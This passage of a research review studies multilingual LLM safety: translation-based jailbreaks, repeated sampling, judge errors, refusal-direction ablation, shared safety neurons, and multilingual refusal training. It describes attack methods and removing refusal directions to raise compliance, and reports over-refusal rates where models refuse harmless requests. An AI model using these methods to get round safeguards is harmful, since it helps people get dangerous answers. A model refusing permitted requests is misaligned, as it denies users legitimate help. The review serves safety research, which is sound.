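Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison between two attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They had comparisons between models and between attacks in mind, but the argument applies equally to languages.

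Judges can break the second condition even when they are equally accurate in both languages. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, the ASR that a judge will report on average is:

expected ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers it wrongly labels unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, but a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second.

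False positives matter most when a model is usually safe. Suppose 5% of answers are truly unsafe in both English and Turkish, and the judge catches 90% of them in each language. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in English and 10% in Turkish, the reported ASRs will be 6.4% and 14%, and the judge's false positives will account for the whole 7.6-point gap.

Real judges vary a good deal in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and two people who each labelled 300 answers agreed with it 93% and 97% of the time on whether an answer was safe. Disagreement between GPT-5.2 and two other judge models was only weakly correlated with the size of τ, so judging errors probably don't explain most of the gaps. But the three judges were split on 18% of the answers behind the 100 largest gaps, compared with 10% of the rest. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-5.2 also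 raised the ASR of one GPT-4o-mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase larger than many of the language gaps in recent models.

Vij and colleagues found larger errors when people at the government institutes checked the judge. Its ratings differed from theirs on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. All the languages scored within about 10 to 15% of English for safety, so the judge's errors were in some cases as large as the differences it was used to measure. In the most common error, the judge rated an answer as safe when it opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which makes a language look safer than it is.

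Jailbreak prompts make judging harder still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 answers and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. A judge's good record on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that it will judge jailbreaks accurately.

### When the judge reverses the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can change the result. They repeated the attack behind the 79% figure for GPT-4, using the same four languages and again counting a request as a success if the attack worked in any of them. They tried 50 AdvBench requests on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a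 classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third uses a judge model with a rubric that covers whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

| Scoring method | Original English requests | Four low-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 12.7% | 96.0% | +83.3 points |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | +61.3 points |
| Judge model with rubric | 8.0% | 2.7% | −5.3 points |

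The researchers read the final answers that the selection step for the trained classifier had picked out for one of the models, Vicuna. In 31 of 50 cases, the model had only translated the request into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it is of no use to an attacker.

The rubric may be wrong, since Nguyen and colleagues did not check their version of it against human labels. It also measures whether an answer is useful, and usefulness may change as a model gets better at the language. Still, the experiment shows that a keyword-based score in a low-resource language can't be treated as a measure of danger.

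### Asking once or asking many times

Two attack success rates lack conceptual coherence when one allows more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a well-known comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first had 392 attempts at each request, and the second had one. Even if each attempt at a request has only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

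Repeating requests produces more successes in English too. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same 50 English requests without any jailbreak text. Under the rubric, no request succeeded when the model answered each one once, but half succeeded at least once when it answered each one 100 times. Repetition may also have raised the 79% figure, which was based on four attempts, compared with one in English.

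Equal numbers of attempts don't fully solve the problem. Suppose that in English a model always fails on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the other 90, while in another language it has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the expected ASR is 10% in both languages. With ten attempts per prompt, where one failure counts as a successful attack, the ASR is still 10% in English but about 65% in the other language.

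Zhang and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, more prompts received a safe answer on some attempts and an unsafe one on others. Two languages can therefore look equally safe when each prompt is tried once but very different when an attacker keeps trying. Both results would be correct, because the first measures how often a single attempt gets an unsafe answer and the second measures how often at least one of several attempts does.

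### The Korean language and a Korean setting

Translated tests keep the original setting, so a Korean prompt may still be about American institutions. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separated language from setting by writing 670 tasks on national security and public safety in four versions, with English or Korean text and an American or Korean setting. For example, a prompt about an American military site became one about a comparable Korean site. Another 565 tasks had no local references, so they needed only an English and a Korean version.

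Researchers from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute tested 14 models. Native Korean speakers adapted the prompts, most of which used role play or other jailbreak devices. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 rather than counting unsafe answers. They used questions specific to each task and gave more weight to more dangerous information.

Models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean, by 10 points on average. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the score by about 4 more points. For two models developed in Korea, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language made significantly less difference when the setting was also Korea, so the effects of language and setting can't always be added together.

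Part of the language effect comes from the prompts, which their writers refined in English through repeated attempts against American models. Translation can spoil wording tuned this way. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak techniques, leaving direct requests of one or two sentences, and counted how often each model complied.

| Models | Compliance in English minus compliance in Korean |
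|---|---|
| Five closed models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) | +4.5 points |
| Five open models (including DeepSeek and Llama) | −6.0 points |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | +15.0 points |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | +7.1 points |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | Near zero |

The average difference shrank from 10 points with jailbreak prompts to 0.9 with direct requests. Some of this drop was inevitable, because models complied with only 9.6% of direct requests overall, which leaves little room for a 10-point difference. But low compliance can't explain why the open models looked safer in Korean with jailbreak prompts but were less safe in Korean with direct requests. The older research on translation would predict the second result. The closed models were safer in Korean on both tests.

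Greater caution explains some of the remaining effect. Models refused more in Korean, sometimes about twice as often, even when the request was harmless. But most models also gave less harmful information in Korean when they did answer.

The judging is also somewhat suspect. The three-judge panel that did best on the original English prompts had an accuracy of 0.88 on them, but only 0.75 on the Korean prompts with a Korean setting. Lee and colleagues switched to a panel whose accuracy varied less across versions, but all three of its judges were among the models or model families being tested. When people scored answers to 97 of the tasks, they again rated all five models checked as safer on the Korean versions, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

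### What a fair comparison requires

A team comparing a model's safety in Turkish and English first needs to decide whether it is measuring the risk to a person who asks once or the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. It should then use the same number of attempts and the same model settings in both languages. If it collects several answers per prompt, it can report both the average failure rate and the share of prompts that fail at least once.

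To deal with the advantage of original wording, researchers could write half of the prompts in Turkish and half in English, then translate each half into the other language. Comparing the two halves would show whether prompts work better in the language they were written in. Before testing, native speakers should check that both versions of a prompt ask for the same thing and sound equally threatening. Where prompts mention local people or institutions, the four-version design of ROK-FORTRESS would separate the effect of the setting from that of the language. Researchers should score jailbreak prompts separately and spend as much effort refining them in Turkish as in English.

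Native speakers also need to label a random sample of each model's answers in both languages, including English. Thirty answers per language, the number in Zhang and colleagues' check, is too few. Even with no errors in 30, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. With a larger sample, the team can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct the ASR:

corrected rate = (reported ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

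In the invented Turkish example above, this gives (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), or 5%, which is the true rate. Using several judges would be safer than using one, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models for multilingual or low-resource work and found only one that combined the verdicts of different judges.

The team should report invalid answers separately and pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. A low attack success rate in Turkish is evidence of better judgement only if the model still answers the harmless Turkish prompts about as often and as sensibly as the English ones.

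## Why does refusal carry over to some languages and not others?

When a model refuses a harmful request in German or Korean, it seems to use much the same internal mechanism as in English. In a language such as Yoruba, the mechanism still works, but harmful requests often fail to set it off. It is less clear why. The model may not recognise the harm, may recognise it without refusing, or may not understand the request well enough to do either. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internals. Very little of it concerns Turkish.

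### Refusal as a direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the refusal direction, they run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations of each group at one layer and token, and subtract:

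r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal in English. The models refused nearly all harmful requests, but answered many of them once the researchers removed this direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how it works. Suppose the average harmless English request lies at (1, 0) and the average harmful one at (5, 3). The refusal direction r is then (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Projecting a new prompt x onto it gives a score:

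score = (x · r) ÷ |r|

The harmless average scores 0.8 and the harmful average scores 5.8. A new prompt at (4, 4) scores (16 + 12) ÷ 5 = 5.6, so the model will probably refuse it. If its translation lies at (2, 1), the score is 2.2, which is closer to the harmless average, so the model may answer.

Researchers can also calculate the harmful-minus-harmless shift in each language and compare it with the English one. The cosine measures how closely the directions of two shifts match (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles). The retained signal, (r_language · r_English) ÷ (r_English · r_English), where r is the shift, also accounts for their lengths.

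| | Shift | Length | Cosine with English | English signal retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 3) | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Language A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Language B | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Refusals could be weak in two languages for different reasons. In language A, the model might barely separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In language B, it might separate them as clearly as in English, but along a direction that doesn't lead to refusal.

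### One direction, many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind XSafety, tested whether the English refusal direction also controls refusal in other languages. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, they machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, not including Turkish: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba.

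Before any intervention, three of the models complied with these shares of 572 harmful prompts:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

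The classifier only distinguished refusal from compliance, so some of the Yoruba responses counted as compliance may be useless text. Japanese and Korean, the two agglutinative languages, had the highest compliance rates after Yoruba in all three models, but they also use their own scripts, which could also explain the rates.

Removing the refusal direction calculated from English prompts raised compliance substantially in every language, across models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Removing any one of them raised compliance to around 90% or higher in almost every other language. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English one added, Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

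However, removing a direction calculated from Yoruba prompts had little effect on refusals in most other languages, especially in Llama and Qwen, which seldom refuse in Yoruba to begin with.

Wang and colleagues changed the activations and saw the behaviour change, which is good evidence that the languages share a refusal mechanism. This fits the earlier statistical result that a single general safety score per model, adjusted for language, predicts answers well. But the team calculated each direction only from harmful prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse. The experiment therefore shows how a model refuses in Thai or Polish when it does refuse, but not how often harmful prompts in those languages trigger the mechanism.

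### Is weak separation the reason for failure?

Wang and colleagues argue that models answer harmful prompts in languages other than English because the models don't separate these prompts well from harmless ones. In their plots, harmful and harmless English prompts formed two distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters lay closer together, and the harmful prompts that the models answered fell between them.

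To measure this, they used the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models. In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Chinese and Thai all scored below 0.25.

The scores are much worse at explaining differences among the other languages. These are Llama's results:

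| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |

Compliance mostly rises with the score here, but it should fall if poor separation caused the failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the separation is poor. That may be right, but then the score isn't a good measure of separation. Gemma's results fit the poor-separation account better, since its score is lowest in Yoruba.

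A second experiment also supports this account. The team calculated the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that a model answered and those it refused, then subtracted it from the activations of the answered prompts. In six languages, the models then refused at least three-quarters of these prompts, and often all of them. So the answered prompts differed from the refused ones in a consistent way, though how best to describe that difference remains open.

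### How much signal survives in four African languages?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They translated questions from an English safety set into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct the translations, and then had them write a localized version of each. They calculated the retained English signal halfway through three models. The first figure in each cell is for literal translations and the second for localized prompts:

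| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

A negative figure means harmful prompts lie slightly in the opposite direction from the English ones. Swahili in Llama was the only combination that retained at least 10% of the signal. The cosines were also low, and most were close to zero, so these languages look more like language B than language A.

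Localization lowered the retained signal in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than about three percentage points. Nearly all of the loss had already occurred in the literal translations.

The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of that loss. Oppong and colleagues took the English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the rest from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction set, rather than translating one harmless set into every language. If the harmless Twi sentences differ from the harmful questions in style or topic, the harmful-minus-harmless shift will include those differences as well as the harm. The literal and localized shifts both subtract the same harmless set, which could also help explain why they were almost identical, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996.

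To check the models' behaviour, the team estimated how likely they were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase from a fixed list. The average probability was only about 1% for both kinds of prompt, but such a list can easily miss answers like the one Llama gave when asked in Swahili for help with a fake bank account. Llama replied that it could not open accounts, and the reviewers judged that it had shown concern for safety.

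### Do the two studies conflict?

Apart from English, the two studies tested different languages. Wang and colleagues tested mainly languages with plenty of online text, while Oppong and colleagues tested only low-resource ones. In Yoruba, which has very little online text, Wang and colleagues also found that refusal carried over badly.

The removal experiments test whether existing refusals depend on a shared direction, whereas the retained signal measures how far harmful prompts as a group move along that direction. A language could have few refusals, all of which depend on the English direction. Gemma's results in Yoruba look rather like that. The model refused over 40% of the prompts, and removing the English direction cut this to about 13%.

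The choice of prompts probably widens the gap between the two studies' results. Wang and colleagues translated both their harmful and harmless prompts from English, so any stylistic difference between the two groups appears in every language and makes the directions look more alike. Oppong and colleagues used separate sources, which would tend to make the directions look less alike. This problem affects the removal experiments less, because they measure behaviour rather than similarity.

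*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) extends Wang and colleagues' dataset to 23 languages (ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource). It tests separately whether harm can be read from the model's activations and whether the direction changes refusal. It attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to models that represent the harm but don't act on it.

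### Eighteen languages in four tiers

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for the point at which refusal fails. They paired 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with harmless ones of the same length and structure, which avoids the mismatch in the African study. They machine-translated the pairs and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B on them.

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
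| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani, Javanese |

With plain translations, Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. In Tier 4 it was close to 80%, compared with about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Any coherent answer that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack here, even a fluent answer to the wrong question.

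The team describes a sharp drop in refusals between Tiers 2 and 3. Llama mainly refused in 75% of cases in Tier 2 but only 31% in Tier 3, and Qwen's share fell from 88% to 50%. These percentages appear to count combinations of language and prompt type rather than individual answers, since each tier has 16 combinations and 5 out of 16 is 31%. Swahili accounts for four of the 16 combinations in Tier 3 and is an outlier, with an ASR of 96% in Qwen and 95% in Aya for plain translations. Llama's ASR in Hindi, also in Tier 3, was only 15%. The drop may therefore depend a good deal on where the researchers placed a few languages, and the Tier 3 average is a poor guide to Turkish.

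The study also tested prompts that mixed English with another language, and these had a moderate to high ASR in every tier. Adding English lowered the average ASR in TukaBench, but its mixed prompts imitated ordinary bilingual speech, while this study's were designed as attacks. When prompts were written in an unfamiliar script, the ASR was above 80% for several languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet and close to zero for some that do. With these prompts especially, an answer that isn't a refusal may just mean that the model misread the prompt.

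### What the activations show in each tier

To test whether the models' activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each language, using only those activations. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The AUC was at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3 but fell close to 0.5 in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The team concludes that in Tier 3 the models usually represent the harm, but too weakly or in the wrong direction to trigger refusal, while in the lowest-resource languages the harm signal breaks down.

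This account is plausible but leaves some questions open. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe could also be reacting to particular words, since the paired prompts differ only in their harmful phrases. When the team classified the failures layer by layer, most were "mixed", with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. They found no case of a strong harm signal with only the refusal suppressed. So even in Tier 3, models don't typically seem to recognise the harm fully and still answer.

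The team also compared the directions that encode harm in English and in other languages. The angle between them was 40 to 65 degrees even in Tier 1, and 85 to 90 degrees in Tier 4. Large angles are hard to interpret because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and because two probes trained on different English prompts might also give different directions. The trend across tiers is more informative than the angles themselves.

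The results on the refusal direction partly agree with those of Wang and colleagues. One main direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in many languages, while additional directions that helped in English either didn't help or made results worse in other languages. The average separation outside English was 62% of the English figure in Aya, 55% in Qwen and 27% in Llama. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers had tuned the directions partly to work in other languages. The separation was near zero in Tier 4.

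Swahili is harder to explain because the results conflict. It had almost no separation along the main direction in any of the three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, but Oppong and colleagues found that in the same Llama model, Swahili kept more of the English signal than any other language. The two teams used different prompts and read the activations at different points, so at least one result probably depends more on the set-up than on Swahili.

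### Safety neurons shared across languages

Other researchers look for individual components instead of directions. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They define a neuron as a single row or column in the matrices that control how a model moves information between tokens. They switched neurons off one at a time, measured how much the model's output changed, and selected those that mattered for jailbreak prompts but not for ordinary ones. A neuron selected in both English and another language is a shared safety neuron.

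Languages that shared more neurons with English had lower ASRs. The team then switched off whole groups of neurons to test whether they affect refusal. The table shows the increase in ASR in percentage points:

| Neurons switched off | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of a language's safety neurons | 25.9 | 36.8 | 32.6 | 36.0 |
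| Only those shared with English | 9.5 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 5.7 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons never added more than three points, so the shared neurons clearly matter. But they account for only about a sixth of the effect in Llama and just over a third in Qwen. The rest comes from neurons outside the overlap with English, or from those neurons and the shared ones in combination. These shares don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that other languages rely on English for their safety, which they draw after calling the two effects "comparable".

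*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found much more sharing. The team examined a different part of the network and kept only neurons that appeared on the lists of all six languages studied. These made up about 0.12% to 0.15% of the neurons analysed, yet switching them off had roughly 90% of the effect of switching off a language's full list. How much of refusal is shared evidently depends on which components researchers examine and how they select them.

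Damage to safety also spreads between languages. Poppi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to be unsafe in one language weakened its refusals in others (cited by Ifebi and colleagues). Upadhayay and Behzadan found that training a model on a new language, even with harmless text, can weaken its safety (cited by Lemofouet and colleagues). Both results are easier to explain if the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for different languages.

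### Is pretraining or safety training the bottleneck?

Before this work on model internals, Shen and colleagues had tried to find the stage of training at which the gap appears. They used Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and translated the same safety data into several languages, so that low-resource languages had as many examples as the others. They trained the model first on example answers and then on preference comparisons. The table gives the harmful share of relevant answers:

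| Version of the model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Example answers in several languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Preference comparisons added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

The refusal gap between languages opened during safety training, which is partly inevitable because a model that hardly refuses in any language can't have much of a gap. Shen and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to pretraining. They argue that their safety data were balanced across languages, so the model must have lacked the knowledge to benefit from the data in low-resource languages.

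The failure of the preference stage gives this some support. That stage relied on a reward model, which learns to pick the better of two answers. The reward model was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. The second figure is no better than chance, so the reward model provided no useful training signal in those languages. Poor machine translation could have caused the same failure, though, since equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal quality.

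Extra multilingual pretraining helped only slightly in a direct test. Shen and colleagues repeated the example-answer training on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with additional multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both the stronger and weaker groups of languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

The table also leaves out irrelevant answers. Meta's chat model gave relevant answers to 90.8% of prompts in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Counting all answers, about 32% were harmful in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, which reverses the gap in the table. These last two figures are approximate because they come from multiplying group averages. The study shows that safety training transferred badly in an early 7B model, but it doesn't cleanly separate weak safety from weak language skills, so it can't show which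 stage is responsible.

### Missed harm, missed refusal or poor comprehension

The three explanations predict different things, although they can overlap in a single answer:

| Explanation | Activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the harm | Harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart | Relevant and harmful |
| It recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | They are easy to tell apart, but harmful ones score low on the refusal direction | Relevant and harmful |
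| It understands too little to comply usefully | Requests in general are hard to tell apart | Off-topic or unintelligible |

Poor comprehension affects how small models respond to harmful requests in low-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that answer requests using a retrieved page. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, but they did not refuse more often. The harmful rate fell only on requests that the models did not understand.

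Comprehension can't be the only reason, however, because larger models understand much more and some still refuse less. The other models in the same study identified between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals in those languages. In TukaBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to more than half of the Yoruba requests, which it could hardly have done without understanding them.

It is much harder to tell whether a model misses the harm or recognises it and answers anyway. Oppong and colleagues argue that Mistral did the second when it agreed, in Swahili, to find a buyer for stolen goods. In their view, it clearly understood the request and failed only to connect it to refusal. But the reviewers noted that the model had a "limited understanding" of this version of the request and failed to understand the literal one. Wang and colleagues restored refusals in Yoruba by adding the refusal direction,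 which shows that the refusal mechanism works in that language. It doesn't show that the model had noticed the harm, because adding the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too.

The probe results are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the reason refusal fails depends on a language's resource level. In the lowest-resource languages, the harm signal itself breaks down, and comprehension is often poor as well. In mid-resource languages, the model detects the harm, but the signal doesn't reach refusal strongly enough. The evidence comes from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational.

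Poor comprehension is the least likely explanation for a capable model's failures in Turkish. Even in Shen and colleagues' early test, 98% of GPT-4's answers to harmful Turkish prompts were relevant, compared with 65% to 82% in the low-resource languages. Turkish also belongs to the tier of languages in which probes could still detect harm. The best guess is that the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal.

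Researchers could test that guess on an open model by collecting harmful Turkish requests it answers and pairing each with a harmless request of the same form. If a probe trained on other Turkish prompts can separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones, the model represents the harm internally. They could then strengthen only the harm signal the probe detects. If the model starts to refuse the harmful requests and still answers the harmless ones, the weak signal was probably the cause.

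## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Training on refusals in many languages has produced the clearest improvement in Turkish. It cut the Turkish attack success rate (ASR) of three small open models from 9–31% to about 2% or less. All three became worse at maths, and two refused many more harmless Turkish requests. Other remedies need less data or leave the model unchanged, but their effects in Turkish are weaker or unreported.

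### Training on refusals in many languages

MSafeTemp, the 60-language test set, also has a training set. Neuwinger and colleagues took 2,000 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix and expanded them into 44 languages, including Turkish, with their template method. They paired the harmful versions with refusals and the harmless versions with helpful answers. Refusals made up about 10% of the training signal and answers to harmless requests about 16%. The rest was ordinary instruction data, which should help a model keep its other skills.

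After this fine-tuning, the team trained the model on preference comparisons. The model answered each prompt several times, a judge model labelled the answers, and the team paired better answers with worse ones. For Apertus-8B, 91% of the 58,272 pairs favoured a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal, so this stage mainly taught the model when not to refuse.

The table shows average results on the HarmBench prompts in 60 languages, along with English tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K).

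| Model and stage | ASR | Over-refusal | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| After preference training | 2.0% | 5.3% | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| After preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% | 62.3 | 76.2 |
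| Apertus-8B, original | 10.3% | 10.3% | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| After preference training | 1.4% | 6.3% | 61.7 | 51.4 |

Fine-tuning tripled Llama's over-refusal, and preference training then brought it almost back to its original level while keeping nearly all of the safety gain. Olmo recovered much less and still refused a fifth of the harmless requests. Apertus ended up better on both safety and over-refusal.

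The language gap also narrowed. Llama's ASR on English prompts from the same templates fell from 9.9% to 0.2%, and its gap shrank from 6 points to about 2. Olmo's gap shrank from about 20 points to under 3.

Over-refusal looks worse on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama refused 4.6% of them before training and 24.8% after both stages. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge rated about a fifth of the prompts harmful, so some of the new refusals may be correct. When the team re-examined a sample of answers from Llama and Apertus, most of the extra refusals after fine-tuning were partial or hedged.

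The loss in maths may come more from the ordinary instruction data than from the refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of that data is the cause, and their results for base models give this some support. When they trained five base models, which have had no chat training, on the safety data alone, maths scores fell by 5 points in one, stayed within a point in two and rose by 4 to 5 points in the other two. The base version of Apertus-v1.5 scored 9 points lower in maths after training on the full mix than after training on the safety data alone. A developer with better instruction data might therefore avoid much of the loss.

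Refusal training can also make models easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues describe fine-tuning open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points when the data included ambiguous, borderline refusals, and filtering these out made the increase smaller.

### What changed in Turkish

Neuwinger and colleagues' results by language include Turkish. These are the figures before training and after both stages:

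| Model | Turkish ASR | Turkish over-refusal | English over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% → 2.1% | 1.1% → 9.5% | 6.4% → 5.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 31.1% → 2.2% | 0.9% → 32.3% | 10.3% → 10.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.9% → 0.9% | 7.6% → 7.0% | 20.8% → 6.2% |

Llama and Olmo refused fewer harmless requests in Turkish than in English before training, but more after it. These extra refusals are a new disadvantage for Turkish speakers, and for Olmo in particular they replaced an earlier one.

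Olmo's over-refusal after training was highest in Swahili, Estonian, Hungarian and Korean, all agglutinative, and Turkish came sixth. But it was only 5.2% in Basque, which is also agglutinative, and Llama's highest rates were in Icelandic, Irish and Yoruba. Morphology may have contributed to Olmo's over-refusal, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

The training and test prompts came from different seeds but the same template method, which probably makes the results look better than they are. MultiJail is a more independent test, but it doesn't include Turkish. Across its nine non-English languages, Llama's average ASR was already low at 3.3% before fine-tuning and fell to 0.9% after. Apertus did not improve, going from 2.1% to 2.3%.

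### Languages absent from training

Sixteen of the test languages were not in the training data, and safety improved in those too:

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |

Transfer to an untrained language doesn't depend on having a close relative in the training data. Some of the untrained languages do have one, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Llama's ASR fell even in Basque, which has no known relatives, from 29.2% to 1.5%.

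Some languages did worse than the averages suggest. Apertus's attack success rate (ASR) in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. In Amharic, which was in the training data, Olmo's ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The model may have become better at giving usable answers in Amharic without learning to refuse harmful requests in it, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

### Is English enough?

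If refusals carry over so well, training on English alone might be enough. RefusEU, a 2026 dataset of refusals in 12 European languages, made it possible to test this. Its creators removed the refusal behaviour from two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then used preference training on different mixtures of languages to restore it.

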